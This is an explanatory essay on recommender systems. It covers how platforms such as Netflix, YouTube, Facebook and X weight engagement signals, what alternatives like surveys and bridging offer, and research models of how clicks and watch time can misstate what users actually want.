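Improved search suggestions in a shopping app reduced how far people scrolled through results by 1.9%, according to *One Hierarchy, Two Systems* (2026). A team that measured engagement by scrolling would have seen this improvement as a drop in engagement.

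Better matching can lead to higher prices, an effect these experiments do not capture. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, studied hotel bookings on Expedia and found that personalised recommendations benefit consumers if prices stay the same. But a hotel shown mainly to the travellers it suits best has less reason to keep its prices low. Once hotels adjust their prices in Kaye's model, consumers end up worse off.

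### Netflix, and benefits measured by engagement

The largest studies come from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to simulate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler. The model was built from five weeks of viewing by two million American subscribers, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. The paper defines engagement as the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day.

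| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation, roughly the method of 2015 | −4% |

Netflix did not make these changes, so the figures depend on the model. The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to groups of about a million people. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched.

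People are much more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them. The same study attributes about 51% of this difference to Netflix recommending titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Putting a title on the screen explains 7%, and the other 42% comes from choosing people on whom the recommendation has an unusually large effect. Most of the recommender's influence therefore comes from matching titles to people well, rather than from displaying them.

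These results show that the recommender is valuable to Netflix. They show that it is valuable to subscribers only if watching more is good for them, which critics of engagement maximisation dispute. Viewers may watch more because they find better films or because they have trouble stopping, so using increased viewing as evidence that recommenders help people assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Zielnicki and colleagues, all of whom Netflix employed or paid, expect better retention to reflect some benefit to consumers, but they decline to make precise claims about it.

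A second Netflix study used more direct signs of satisfaction. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, reported on an experiment with 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the old recommender, while the other received every improvement that Netflix introduced during that time. The improvements had these effects:

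- Hours watched rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles played rose by 1.2%.
- The number of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%.
- The number of thumbs-up ratings rose by 0.57%.
- The share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly.

People found more titles they liked, but the average title was about as good as before. The researchers think the better recommender led people to play some extra, less suitable titles. Playing these is a modest benefit if people would otherwise have been bored, and possibly a loss if they would have preferred to sleep.

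Netflix trains its recommender on plays, viewing time and thumb ratings, as stand-ins for whether members will stay subscribed. The study therefore measures success partly by signals the recommender is built to increase, so even the thumb ratings are not fully independent evidence.

The argument is only partly circular, because some of the other evidence does not depend on time spent. Lower prices and less scrolling are benefits on almost any view. Estimates of consumer surplus are less independent than they look, because economists infer them from people's choices and so assume people choose what is good for them. Bohren and colleagues avoided much of the problem by measuring welfare directly, though in an experiment rather than on a live platform.

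### Does too much choice make people worse off?

The case for recommenders often relies on the idea that a large selection is itself harmful. The best-known evidence is a study from 2000 in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting stall in a Californian grocery shop. Of the people who stopped at the stall, 3% later bought jam when it offered 24 varieties, compared with 30% when it offered six.

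Later research found no general effect of this kind. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was close to zero, but results varied widely, and in some experiments people did better with more choice. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results from about 7,200 participants and found that a large selection was more likely to do harm when the options were complicated, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted or they were trying to choose with little effort.

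A tired person looking for a film may well meet several of these conditions. But recommenders can be useful even when choosing is pleasant, because nobody can check all 10,000 videos in the earlier example. We can learn little about that situation from experiments with six or 24 jams, because a shopper can look at 24 jars in a minute.

The research is more relevant to how many recommendations to show. In 2010 Dirk Bollen and colleagues gave people lists of either five or twenty recommended films. The longer list of good films was more attractive but harder to choose from, and people were no happier with their choice. A recommender that narrows down a huge catalogue can still make choosing difficult if it shows too many good options at once.

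### Feeds that add to the overload

A more serious objection is that many feeds increase the amount of material competing for people's attention. Suppose a woman follows friends and clubs that post 60 items a day. She could read them all and be finished. A recommender that picks out the best 20 saves her time. If it instead adds 200 posts from strangers, she has more to look at than before, and the feed no longer has an end. By Simon's rule, only the first recommender reduces the demands on her attention, even if the second chose its 200 posts from a billion.

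Unrequested recommendations are now a large part of social media. In the US government's antitrust case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg found in November 2025 that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. The rest included content from accounts that people had chosen to follow, but much of it came from recommendations.

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, accepts that recommenders respond to information overload but argues that they reduce users' autonomy, because they influence what people see, usually without informed consent, and people often have to accept them or leave the service. Stray and colleagues also tie a recommender's usefulness to users' control over what it shows, but warn that this control can be illusory. Fake settings can make people more satisfied, and people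 may not notice even large effects from settings that work.

Defenders of ranking reply that without it, users would face every available item. This is true of video sites and large shops. Search helps only people who know what to ask for, and a chronological list of every new upload would be useless. Even in the Netflix simulation, where the catalogue was small and people could still search or continue a series, random recommendations reduced engagement by 16%.

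The reply is weaker for a feed of accounts that the user chose herself, because there may be few posts to filter. Sixty posts a day take five minutes to skim at five seconds each. But someone who follows 2,000 accounts that each post five times a day would need almost 14 hours, so she needs some kind of filter even if the platform adds no posts from other accounts.

The need for a filter is also little reason to choose one aim for it over another. GroupLens ranked articles by the rating it predicted a reader would give, a shop can rank by likely purchase or by price, and a bestseller list ranks everything the same way for everyone. All of these spare people from examining the whole pool without ranking items by how long a platform expects someone to keep watching.

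## How an engagement target enters a ranking algorithm

Large platforms typically build a feed in four stages, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute:

1. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules.
2. Candidate retrieval makes a quick, rough selection from what may be billions of items.
3. Ranking gives each candidate a score for one user at one moment.
4. Re-ranking adjusts the order, for example to add variety.

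Platforms make a rough selection first because scoring every item would take too much computing. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the process through code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It discards posts more than 48 hours old, scores the rest, and then adjusts the scores. For example, the default settings multiply a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from a stranger and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps 56% of its score. Finally, the software adds advertisements and suggested accounts.

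To score a post, a ranking algorithm first predicts how the user will respond to it. X's 2025 model estimated 15 probabilities for each post, such as the chance that the user would like it, reply to it or repost it. Most large platforms make these estimates from how similar users responded to similar posts, which is also the idea behind collaborative filtering. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of what they see leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, people are hard to predict. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

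### The formula and its weights

The software combines the predictions into a score:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of action)

The symbol Σ means that the software does this multiplication for every action and adds the results. A video site can use expected minutes of viewing in place of a probability.

Engineers can estimate from past behaviour how likely a user is to take an action such as replying, but people choose how much weight each action gets in the ranking. How many likes a reply should be worth depends on what the company wants the feed to achieve, so the weights turn the company's general aim into an instruction to the software.

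Suppose three posts could go at the top of a woman's feed: a friend's holiday photo, a guide to repairing a bicycle and an insulting post about politics. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Score if a reply has weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Bicycle guide | 12% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.52 |
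| Political insult | 5% | 6% | 0.11 | 1.25 |

With the first set of weights, the photo comes first and the insult last. The second set reverses the order, although the posts and predictions are the same. The insult moves into first place once a reply is worth more than three likes, and the whole order reverses once a reply is worth more than eight. Doubling every weight would not change the order, because only the weights' relative sizes matter.

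Engineers choose a ranking algorithm's goal when they decide which actions to predict and which multipliers to apply to the predictions. Some platforms instead use a neural network that produces a single score directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute explains that, in this case, engineers assign values to users' past actions, such as likes and follows, and train the network on those values. They therefore choose the goal before training.

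### How YouTube and Facebook changed their targets

In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with EdgeRank, a formula that its engineers wrote by hand. It combined the user's closeness to the person posting with a weight for the type of post, and it favoured newer posts. It used no machine learning, but it already leaned towards engagement, because the engineers based the type weights on their guesses about what people would find engaging.

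YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, which dealt with misleading thumbnails but also suited its advertising business. *Agentic AI* treats these two explanations as compatible. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, cite YouTube's report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term. Their paper combines public evidence with views from a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms.

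In a 2016 paper, YouTube's researchers wrote that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had "orders of magnitude more" viewing data. This is a technical reason that would also apply to a video site without advertising. By 2019, YouTube was also using predicted survey answers in its ranking.

Facebook had replaced EdgeRank with machine learning by 2018, when it introduced a target called "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. For each post, the software predicted the chance of each kind of interaction, applied weights that staff had set and adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the person posting. A reshare counted for as much as 30 likes.

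In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The next year it cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 but kept a high weight on comments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests that this change probably helped divisive posts, because they attract comments, though the leaked documents are not conclusive.

The new target did not directly reward time spent. In January 2018 Facebook told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The figure covers changes from the previous quarter, so it does not measure the effect of the new weights, but it shows that a company funded by advertising will sometimes accept a drop in time spent on its site.

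Facebook also tested the new ranking by withholding it from some users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them.

### The weights that X has published

Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023. In an accompanying file of weights, a reply counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted as much as 150. Negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", also had a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes this as good for users, who could improve their feeds by indicating what they did not want.

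Some settings had a more direct commercial purpose. Anyone could buy a blue tick through a subscription, and the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors who had one by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer operated in the 2025 code, although the model still took the blue tick into account.

The 2025 release listed 30 weights and gave each a default of zero, because X sets the real values elsewhere. Outsiders could see which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. In January 2026 X published a rewritten system that makes its predictions with a model based on Grok, the language model behind its chatbot. X says the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

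Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes about sixty predictions, each with its own weight. X has since changed some of the weights. The table compares August with early December, using figures from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows the code releases.

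| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Marking it "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |

The penalty for "not interested" grew, but the weight on likes grew faster, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. A large weight also matters less if the action is rare. If a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance that the user copies its link, the December weights add 0.035 points to its score for the like and 0.02 for the link.

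The list of weights shows only part of X's goals. X labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and its code describes a rule that gives those posts no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks the rule is active but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Bekavac and Mayer also note that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it discloses.

Still, the published weights strongly suggest that X ranks mainly by predicted engagement. X gives more weight to copying a link than to a like, which fits the view of many workshop participants that active forms of engagement are better for retention. But active engagement doesn't always mean approval, and a Stanford-led study found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest (Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026)).

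Moving to language models does not by itself change the target. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on merging such models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Better predictions would make Meta more effective at pursuing whatever goal it sets. On the smaller network Bluesky, users can set the goal themselves through MySky, a feed that lets them see and change how it ranks posts. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduced the feed in September.

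### Recommenders with other targets

A shop can use the same pipeline to rank products by likely sales or expected profit, rather than by how long they keep customers browsing. Suppose one lamp has a 4% chance of selling and earns the shop $10 in profit, while another has a 2% chance and earns $30. The first lamp ranks higher on likely sales, but the second ranks higher on expected profit because it earns an average of 60 cents each time the shop displays it, compared with 40 cents for the first.

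A platform can also rank by how satisfied it expects users to be. It asks a small random sample of users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used such surveys.

The prediction can go into the same formula. Suppose the woman in the earlier example has a 50% chance of saying the photo was worth her time, an 80% chance for the bicycle guide and a 20% chance for the insult. If likes, replies and a positive answer each have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.71, the bicycle guide 0.94 and the insult 0.31. The bicycle guide now ranks first, so any of the three posts can rank first depending on the target.

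In 2020, Facebook tested ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question. This reduced views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days. In a separate test, Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. This raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

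However, survey results depend on the question asked. Platform staff reported that people answer "Do you like this post?" quite differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the company partly used the answers to justify a target its staff already had in mind.

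Another approach, called bridging, rewards approval from people who usually disagree. For example, if there are two political camps of equal size, one post might get likes from 30% of the first camp and 2% of the second, while another gets likes from 12% of each. The first post ranks higher on total likes, with an average of 16% against 12%. If the software instead ranks posts by their lower percentage, the second comes out ahead, with 12% against 2%.

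Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts on X, uses bridging to decide which notes to display. Twitter's researchers found that the notes bridging selected scored better on helpfulness and on correcting false information. An internal Facebook study found that comments engaging a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute says that platforms have made only limited use of bridging, so there is less evidence about how it would affect a whole feed.

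Editors and trained raters can also define the target. Google pays raters to label content for its search engine, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Sweden's public radio broadcaster has ranked news in its app using its editors' scores for news value and public-service value. People may disagree about which values a platform should promote, but ranking by replies also promotes some posts over others.

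Retention is an obvious target for a company that wants loyal users, but it is hard to put into a formula that scores one post at a time. Engineers can instead weight likes, replies and other actions, and look for the weights that keep the most people coming back. Testing these weights properly takes large, long experiments, so a company can try only a few combinations. Comparing existing users is quicker, but people who comment a lot may stay for reasons unrelated to commenting. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to solve this problem.

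### What other targets cost in engagement

Few companies publish how changing a target affects engagement. Some results have come from company statements, leaked documents and journalists' books. Cunningham et al. and the Knight First Amendment Institute have collected several of them.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
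| Facebook removed some quality measures for a test group | Most measures of activity up after one month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook demoted posts that it predicted users would call "bad for the world" | People opened the app less often | Facebook adopted a weaker version |

In the first two cases, favouring quality reduced engagement a little at first and increased it somewhat later. YouTube had a reason to publicise a success, but the Facebook result was similar and did not come from a company announcement. In the third case, Facebook judged the loss of visits too high and gave up some of the benefit. The evidence does not show whether those visits would have recovered.

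*Better Feeds* concludes from other experiments that platforms can adopt different values with only low to moderate losses in engagement. This seems a fair reading for modest changes that keep most of the existing ranking. The effect of dropping predicted engagement and ranking only by surveys or bridging is less clear.

The timing of these effects matters because of how companies decide what to launch. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can maximise something:

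- goals for the whole company or a team, such as revenue or daily users
- goals that a team measures over six to twelve months against users who did not get its changes
- the results of a one- or two-week test before launch
- the quantities in the ranking formula

A company may want people to keep using its platform for years and still reject a change because clicks fell during a two-week test. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos could easily have failed a test that short. The pressure towards engagement can therefore come from how managers evaluate a ranking formula as well as from the formula itself.

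### The proposals in *Better Feeds*

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposals address several of these levels. The core guidance, which it designed for US law, would require platforms to:

- publish the data and weights that their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value to users, and how they evaluate the teams that design recommenders
- offer a choice of recommenders, including at least one that aims at long-term value, and respect users' settings about what to show or block
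- give minors a recommender that aims at long-term value by default, or one without personalisation if the platform knows too little about what benefits them
- exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them

Outside the US, the proposals would make long-term value the default for adults too. They would let platforms keep using personal data and engagement signals.

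The YouTube and Facebook results support running long experiments, since a test of three weeks or a month would have led to the wrong conclusion. X's 2025 release set every weight to zero, which shows why the institute asks for the weights as well as the code. However, publishing the weights helps people who want to game the feed.

The proposals are weaker on measuring long-term value. The institute defines it as what people want when they think carefully about their lives, rather than on impulse. But ranking changes seldom shift overall satisfaction with a platform enough for experiments to detect, and effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically smaller than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A platform could therefore choose retention as its measure of long-term value and change very little, though the proposals would require it to disclose that choice publicly.

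### Prediction and purpose

Almost all of these alternatives still depend on predicting what users will do. Cunningham and colleagues write that predicting a survey answer is "no different in principle" from predicting a like or a reply. The models that predict survey answers also learn partly from engagement data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes engagement prediction as the core logic of social media recommenders, even where it is only a small part of the code. On this view, adding a survey to the formula corrects an engagement-based system without replacing it.

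A ranking algorithm can predict an action without being designed to encourage it. The weight given to each prediction determines whether a post ranks higher, lower or the same when the action is more likely. X predicts who will mark a post "not interested" so that it can show the post to fewer of them. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, a change that required no new predictions.

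This reply answers the claim that recommenders must maximise engagement because they predict behaviour, but it does less to solve the practical problem that platforms can predict some things much better than others. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. A well-calibrated model this weak will predict similar answers for most posts, so the survey rarely changes their order unless its weight is high. A company could add a satisfaction target in good faith and still rank its feed mostly by clicks. To avoid this, it would have to collect better survey data or give the survey more weight, and accept some loss of engagement if satisfaction and engagement conflict.

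## Why clicks and watch time can misstate what users want

A recommender can serve people badly even if the company behind it wants nothing from them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only aim is to make its users better off. The platform cannot observe how well off they are, so it tracks what they do and offers more of whatever keeps them watching. Depending on the content, users can end up much happier or gain nothing.

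Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of crisps. The host cannot tell from the bowl whether the guests loved the crisps and want more, or ate them without thinking and now hope somebody will move the bowl.

### A user with two selves

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. She watches a feed one item at a time, and after each item one of two things happens:

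- If the item appealed to her impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The probability of this is *p*, the "moreishness" of the content.
- Otherwise her reflective self decides. It continues if it still wants more and leaves if it has had enough.

The user's reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else, which would have been worth *W* to her. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, allowing for the risk that the impulsive self will keep her there.

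A session therefore has two parts. In the first, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to hook her. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the parts together:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

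If the second formula gives a negative number, she stays away, and both her session length and her welfare are zero. Only the reflective self's gains count as welfare.

### Two ways to double a session

Suppose W is 1, v is 3, q is 0.8 and nothing in the feed hooks her. She watches five items and gains 2 from each. The platform then tries two changes, each of which doubles the length of her sessions.

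| Feed | p | q | v | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Better videos | 0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 10 | 21 |
| More moreish videos | 0.83 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The better videos more than double her welfare and the moreish ones halve it, but the platform records ten items in both cases. Even a complete record of session lengths would not always help, because swapping p and q leaves their pattern unchanged. With v at 3, a feed with p at 0.9 and q at 0.8 produces the same pattern of session lengths as one with p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, with an average of 14 items. Her welfare is 1 on the first feed and 16 on the second.

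If the platform keeps making the videos more moreish, her sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.91, when she watches 15 items and her welfare is zero. If p rises any further, she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. The monopolist in Ichihashi and Kim's model could also leave its user with no net benefit, but it did so to earn more, whereas this platform does so because it has misread her behaviour.

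Moreishness is not always bad, since gripping videos may also be better ones. Suppose that raising p from 0 towards 1 also raises v from 3 towards 4. The user's welfare then peaks at 11.5, when p is 0.55 and she watches about six items. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to 0.94, at which point she would watch almost 20 items and gain nothing.

Engagement can also be a misleading measure when users don't act on impulse. Someone who wants to mend a tap might watch two short videos worth 3 each, or a drawn-out series of five worth 1.4 each. With W at 1, she gains 4 from the short videos and 2 from the series, but the series produces more engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest for longer while giving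 her less per item.

The same reasoning identifies when maximising engagement is nearly harmless: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds α and every v lies within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Suppose α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 3 and the best content produces sessions of five items. The user can then lose at most 0.66 in welfare, out of a possible total of about 10. A library of short lectures might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes lectures, gossip and pranks probably would not.

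The model leaves out much of what real platforms record, including likes, comments and searches. It also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be like. If they don't, they could keep returning to an app that makes them worse off, so the model may understate the harm.

### Separating value from temptation

A platform cannot solve the problem just by recommending what people say is good, because they may not watch it. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

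In their model, each item offers a user some *enrichment*, which is the benefit she really wants, and some *temptation*, which is its immediate pull. She compares the items on her screen with whatever she could do elsewhere, and picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

When she rates something afterwards, her rating follows the same formula with a larger λ, because rating involves more reflection than choosing. The scores in the table are invented, and λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings.

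| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Prank clip | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Online gambling (elsewhere) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | |
| Exam revision (elsewhere) | 9 | 1 | 3 | |

Suppose her alternative is gambling. A recommender that ranks by ratings offers the documentary, but she gambles instead and gets 1. One that ranks by clicks offers the prank clip, and she gets 2. The science show would give her 6, but neither ranking puts it first. If the platform shows her both the science show and the prank clip, she picks the clip, so an extra recommendation can make her worse off.

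If she would otherwise be revising, all three videos would draw her away from something better, so the platform would help her most by showing her nothing or something she will ignore.

To use this model, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation from choices and ratings, which mix the two in different proportions. If the platform knew both values of λ, it could work out from the scores of 3.5 and 6.5 that the documentary's enrichment is 8 and its temptation 2. In practice it also has to estimate λ for each user. Anwar and colleagues describe users and items with short lists of numbers, as matrix factorisation does, and adjust the numbers until the model reproduces people's choices and ratings. They assume that the choice scores of outside activities follow a bell curve, and that brief surveys can measure how enriching those activities are on average.

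The system then recommends the item with the highest value of

(chance she picks it × its enrichment) + (chance she doesn't × average enrichment elsewhere)

Anwar and colleagues prove that no other strategy does better than this method if the platform knows everything except which outside activity is available at that moment. In a test with 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the scores from past behaviour.

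Another test used real film ratings from MovieLens. The dataset does not record which films the site had recommended when people chose what to watch, so the researchers simulated those choices, and their method again did best. All these tests simulated behaviour using the model's own assumptions, so they show that the method could work if people behave that way. Nobody has shown that it improves real viewing. It would go wrong, for example, if people gave high ratings to films they thought they ought to like.

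In one result, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, because it kept users away from those worse alternatives. Whether an absorbing feed harms someone therefore depends partly on what they would otherwise be doing.

### The people who supply the signal

Behavioural data can also mislead because some people supply more of it than others. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, modelled a platform that ranks news by popularity. Each click adds one point to an article's score, and each like or share adds a further η points, a number the platform chooses. In the model, people click more on articles that seem to match their views and on articles near the top. They like or share only articles close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so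 more readily.

Suppose a platform ranks articles by clicks plus η times shares. A moderate article with 60 clicks and 3 shares outranks an extreme one with 40 clicks and 12 shares when η is 1, by 63 points to 52. The extreme article ranks higher once η passes about 2.2. Its higher position then brings it more clicks, which help keep it there.

In the model, raising η increases engagement but also makes what people read less accurate and more polarised. The platform's preferred η is generally too high for society. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on each like or share, which would give the platform a reason to lower it. Personalising the ranking, so that the behaviour of like-minded users counts for more, raises both engagement and polarisation but has little effect on accuracy.

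In this model, users need not regret what they read. A reader may be happy with an extreme article that she agrees with, even though it harms public debate. Asking her whether she liked the article would not reveal that harm.

Germano and colleagues tested this prediction with surveys from Italy and the United States, taken before and after Facebook gave reshares more weight in 2018. After the change, people who relied on the internet for political news, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions and more hostile to the other side, compared with people who did not. This fits the model, but the two groups may have been diverging for other reasons. Randomised experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no significant effect of ranking on political attitudes within three months. Germano and colleagues reply that attitudes may take longer to change, and that an experiment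 on a small share of users cannot show what happens when everyone's feed changes at once.

Ranking by behaviour can go wrong even without a commercial platform or personalisation. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* cites MusicLab, an experiment that offered people songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Early popularity brought a song more listeners, so different songs became hits in otherwise identical groups. A song's quality, as judged by people who could not see its popularity, was a poor guide to its success.

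### What users say about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed participants both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

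The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied.

| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
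| User feels worse about the other side | +0.17 |
| User feels happy | +0.12 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose to those in a chronological list, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased time spent on the site, so in politics at least, usage and stated preference differed.

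The audit covers a short period before Twitter became X, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They judged twenty tweets in a survey, which is different from scrolling past them. The ranked feed could include tweets from strangers, so some of the difference may come from the source of the tweets rather than their order.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, largely avoided that last problem by studying only posts from accounts that people followed. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with those people's stated values, but what the algorithm promoted from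 among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

The same study suggests that likes and reposts are much better evidence of users' values than replies are. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. If X's heavy weight on replies causes the mismatch, the company could reduce it by changing the weights, while still learning from behaviour. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people.

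### Regret and lost time

Several studies have asked people which sessions they regret, and found that time spent is a rather poor guide. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), the gap between how long people meant to use social media and how long they did predicted regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session. Participants described both knowing they had overrun but being unable to stop, and noticing only afterwards how much time had passed. Being knowingly unable to stop closely resembles the second part of a session in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

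*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 phone screenshots, found that people felt much less regret when they could give a reason for opening an app. They were less likely to regret staying on it if they looked at posts and messages from people they had chosen to follow, and more likely to regret it if they looked at content the app recommended.

People can also be happier with longer use. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes an experiment with a YouTube app that had a "Focus" mode built around search and an "Explore" mode built around recommendations. People with only the Focus mode watched somewhat longer than those with only the Explore mode (a median of 145 minutes against 117), but felt more in control and more satisfied. Satisfaction was highest when people could switch between the modes, so they did find recommendations useful some of the time.

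The pull of a feed also varies from person to person. Suppose two people use the feed in the earlier example, but p is 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. The first watches six items and her welfare is 9, while the second watches 14 and her welfare is 1. A platform that tunes its feed to total viewing will learn mostly from the second person because she supplies most of the data, even though she benefits less from the feed.

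Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can make it harder to stop an activity or start another, so people with ADHD may often be in the second person's position. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon interviewed six users with ADHD and theorised that personalised recommendations worsen these users' difficulties with self-regulation and affect their relationships. Six interviews can show how this happens to some people, but not how common it is or whether it is less common among people without ADHD.

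Self-reported regret is an imperfect measure of harm. People may misremember what they intended, or report regret because they think they ought to feel it. Minimising regret would also be a poor target, since a platform could eliminate it by driving everyone away. In the earlier example where better videos were also more gripping, even the best feed for the user led her to watch about one more item than she wanted.
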